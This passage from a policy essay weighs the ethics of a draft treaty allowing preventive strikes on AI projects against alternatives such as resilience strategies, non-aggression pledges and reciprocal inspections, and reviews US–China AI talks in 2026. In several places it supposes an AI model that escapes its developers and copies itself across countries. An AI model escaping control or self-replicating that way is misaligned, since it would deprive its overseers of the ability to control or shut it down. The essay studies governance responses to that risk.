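Suppose states did create a body that could rule against any of them. A permission to strike that depended on its rulings would treat like cases alike if the body applied the same standard of proof to every laboratory. A state acting on that permission would also not fit Kant's description of the unjust enemy. On Korsgaard's account, a state could will that everyone follow the rule if it wanted to prevent runaway AI, but not if it wanted to protect its own lead, since the body would sometimes rule against the leading state.

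Hare's test is harder to pass. A government that sincerely believed a laboratory was safe would have to accept a strike on it because others had looked at the evidence and disagreed. People accept verdicts like that from courts they trust. Representatives behind Rawls's veil might turn out to represent a weak country, so they would probably prefer this version to the open one, though they might still prefer no preventive force at all.

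Whether the rule passes Scanlon's test depends on how the institution works. People who work in a data centre have a weaker objection if a neutral party has checked the evidence, the government has had a chance to evacuate them, and their families can claim money already in escrow. People elsewhere could still reasonably reject the rule if the institution were so slow that they would die in a catastrophe a quicker procedure would have prevented.

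The draft treaty does worse on several counts. The same breach could lead to a formal finding against Brazil but not against the United States or China, so the draft does not treat like cases alike. Representatives who did not know which country they represented would have little reason to choose a council on which two countries could each shield itself from a finding. And because a party may strike before any ruling, the draft still lets a state judge its own case when the decision matters most.

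### When the danger is faster than the council

Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting has a price. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 it cost far more to stop. With AI the interval could be days. A party that followed Article XI step by step might wait six days before an inspector entered a suspected site, plus however long the Council took to agree. The agreement rates one H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a secret cluster would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the following times:

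| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 56 hours |
| 100,000 | under 6 hours |

The procedure is quick enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips but far too slow for one of 100,000. However, crossing the limit doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous. Several harmless models have already crossed it, and the Council might still have weeks to act after that point. A cluster of 100,000 chips would also be hard to hide. Any council would find it much harder to deal with an escaped model that was copying itself from one country to another.

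In the invented example of nine states and 100 projects, judging together cut the number of harmless projects struck from about 36 to about five. This gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose every timely strike on a dangerous project works, but the council acts too late on some share of the dangerous projects. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a strike, the council is still the better choice as long as that share is below about 16%. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad, the share has to be below about 1.6%. Someone who expects extinction will tolerate almost no delay, unless they also think unauthorised strikes could start a nuclear war.

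Some urgent measures can be taken without an attack. Under the draft, the technical body may order a pause in a monitored training run, and its head may change the compute limits immediately for 30 days while the Council considers whether to keep the change. States could extend this division of powers by letting a technical body order a shutdown within hours but allowing only a full council to authorise force. That would help if the government was willing to obey the order. If it refused, it would gain a few days but also give the council much better evidence against it.

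### Rules that need no permission to strike

A state can also prepare to survive a rival's AI without attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

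Every government could accept other countries making themselves more resilient to attack, because one country's backup power stations do not endanger its neighbours. Defences against weapons are more threatening, as Washington and Moscow found with missile shields. But resilience is expensive, so poor countries could not follow the same strategy. It also mainly protects against an enemy who has AI, so a country that could withstand a cyberattack might still have no defence against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

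In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, suggests the opposite of a permission, that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI. He admits that promises alone would not overcome their distrust, so he also proposes better intelligence, continued investment to keep either from falling far behind, and the capacity to retaliate. India and Pakistan, which are more hostile to each other, set a precedent in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when their soldiers were fighting.

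Mazarr's case depends on how superintelligence arrives. He expects many small advances, uneven across fields, with no single moment at which a government must act or submit. If he is right, a state gives up little by promising not to strike. If one laboratory instead went from ordinary AI to superintelligence in a few months, rival governments would be under enormous pressure to break that promise.

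Reciprocal inspection deals more directly with that fear. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. If one side cheated, the other could leave the treaty and build missiles again, but it had no permission to bomb the cheater's plant. The United States left and resumed building missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation. For AI, that response could make matters worse, because a second country racing towards superintelligence would add to the danger of losing control.

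States could still adopt the inspections that Scher and colleagues propose without Article XII. The drafters note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but say they made it explicit because they think deterrence is central to making the agreement work. Inspection conflicts with Mazarr's plan to protect American AI partly by hiding and dispersing it. Some contributors to the volume by Perry World House and RAND doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

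### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun with much smaller steps. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that he would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

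Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each country would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent that broke into foreign computers might qualify. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue now existed but the channel was still being set up. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

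Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision. Neither government seems to have announced a formal round of the dialogue by the end of the month, and the leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they had announced provided for inspections, limited training or dealt with attacks on AI projects.

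Even a channel this modest would work badly alongside a rule permitting strikes. If Washington called Beijing to say that an American system had escaped, it would give China credible evidence to justify an attack. A government in that position would have a strong reason to say nothing until it had regained control of the system, even though a warning would be most useful to everyone else before then. The two governments could remove that reason by promising not to attack a project whose government reports an accident promptly and lets the other side watch the shutdown.
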